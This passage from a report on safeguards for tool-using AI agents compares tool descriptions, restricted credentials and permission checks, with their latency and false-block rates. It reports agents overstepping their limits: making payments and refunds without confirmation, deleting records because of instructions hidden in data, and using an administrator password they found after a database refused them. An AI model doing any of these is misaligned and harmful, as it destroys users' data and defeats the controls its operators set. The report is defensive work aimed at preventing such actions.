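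Telling a model about its tools' effects is a much weaker safeguard than enforcing a check based on them. A small model was trained on office tools and then tested on 547 online-shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools. It paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times, compared with 7 times before the training. When the effects were added to the tool descriptions and some of the training tools were renamed, the number fell to 19, which could be chance. A larger model might make better use of the descriptions, but a guard could refuse every destructive call that the user hasn't confirmed.

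### Separate credentials

If the shop gives an agent that works on tests an account with access only to `shop_test`, B and D will fail, and so will C whenever the variable points to production. No guard has to find the target or read a tag. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a similar restriction for FLINT, which turns questions about financial data into database queries and runs them all through a read-only connection.

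An agent that has to change production data is harder to restrict. Kaya and colleagues tested limited accounts based mostly on the database vendors' advice. These accounts could not drop tables, but on every system except Kafka they could still delete individual rows or records, so they would block B but allow D. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the limited accounts barely reduced the loss of original rows. Between a third and just over half of that loss came from deletions requested by an instruction hidden in the data. The accounts did prevent the loss on Valkey and Kafka.

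An agent may also find a more powerful credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in an application table, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. The model Qwen3.5-9B accounted for 20 of those 24 trials, out of 70 in which it saw the password. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a separate program holds the credentials and makes approved calls for the agent. This keeps the agent from misusing those credentials, but the company still has to remove any others from places the agent can read.

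### Delay and false blocks

Published delays range from a fraction of a millisecond to a few hundred:

| Check | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Comparing a record's version inside the command | 0.10 ms |
| Checking a condition inside the command | 0.19 ms |
| PostgreSQL's strictest transaction setting | 0.68 ms |
| Checking permissions through an online service | 53 ms |
| The same permission check on the user's computer | 174 ms |
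| Screening by a small language model | 50 to 200 ms |
| Starting an isolated environment | 100 to 300 ms |

The first three figures come from Zheng and colleagues, and the others come from *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026). Uchibeke founded the company that makes the permission check. Its online version finished 99% of requests within 77 ms, excluding network time between the user's computer and the service. The local version was slower because it had to start a Python program each time. The check compares each call with a list of permissions and limits without reading the live system, so a state-aware check would need extra time for its queries. Even at 300 ms per check, a task with 100 checked calls would take only 30 seconds longer.

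False blocks and unnecessary questions are likely to be a bigger drawback than this. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked the user before using any tool not marked as safe. The share of destructive pairs without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%, with the remainder due to mislabeled tools. But for tools that looked destructive but weren't, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who have to approve so many harmless calls may stop reading the requests.

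A guard that reads the state could prompt the owner much less often, although Yao and colleagues didn't test one. Out of 100 copies of call C, 98 reach the test database. A guard that decides by the type of tool would prompt the owner for all 100, while one that reads the variable would prompt for only two.
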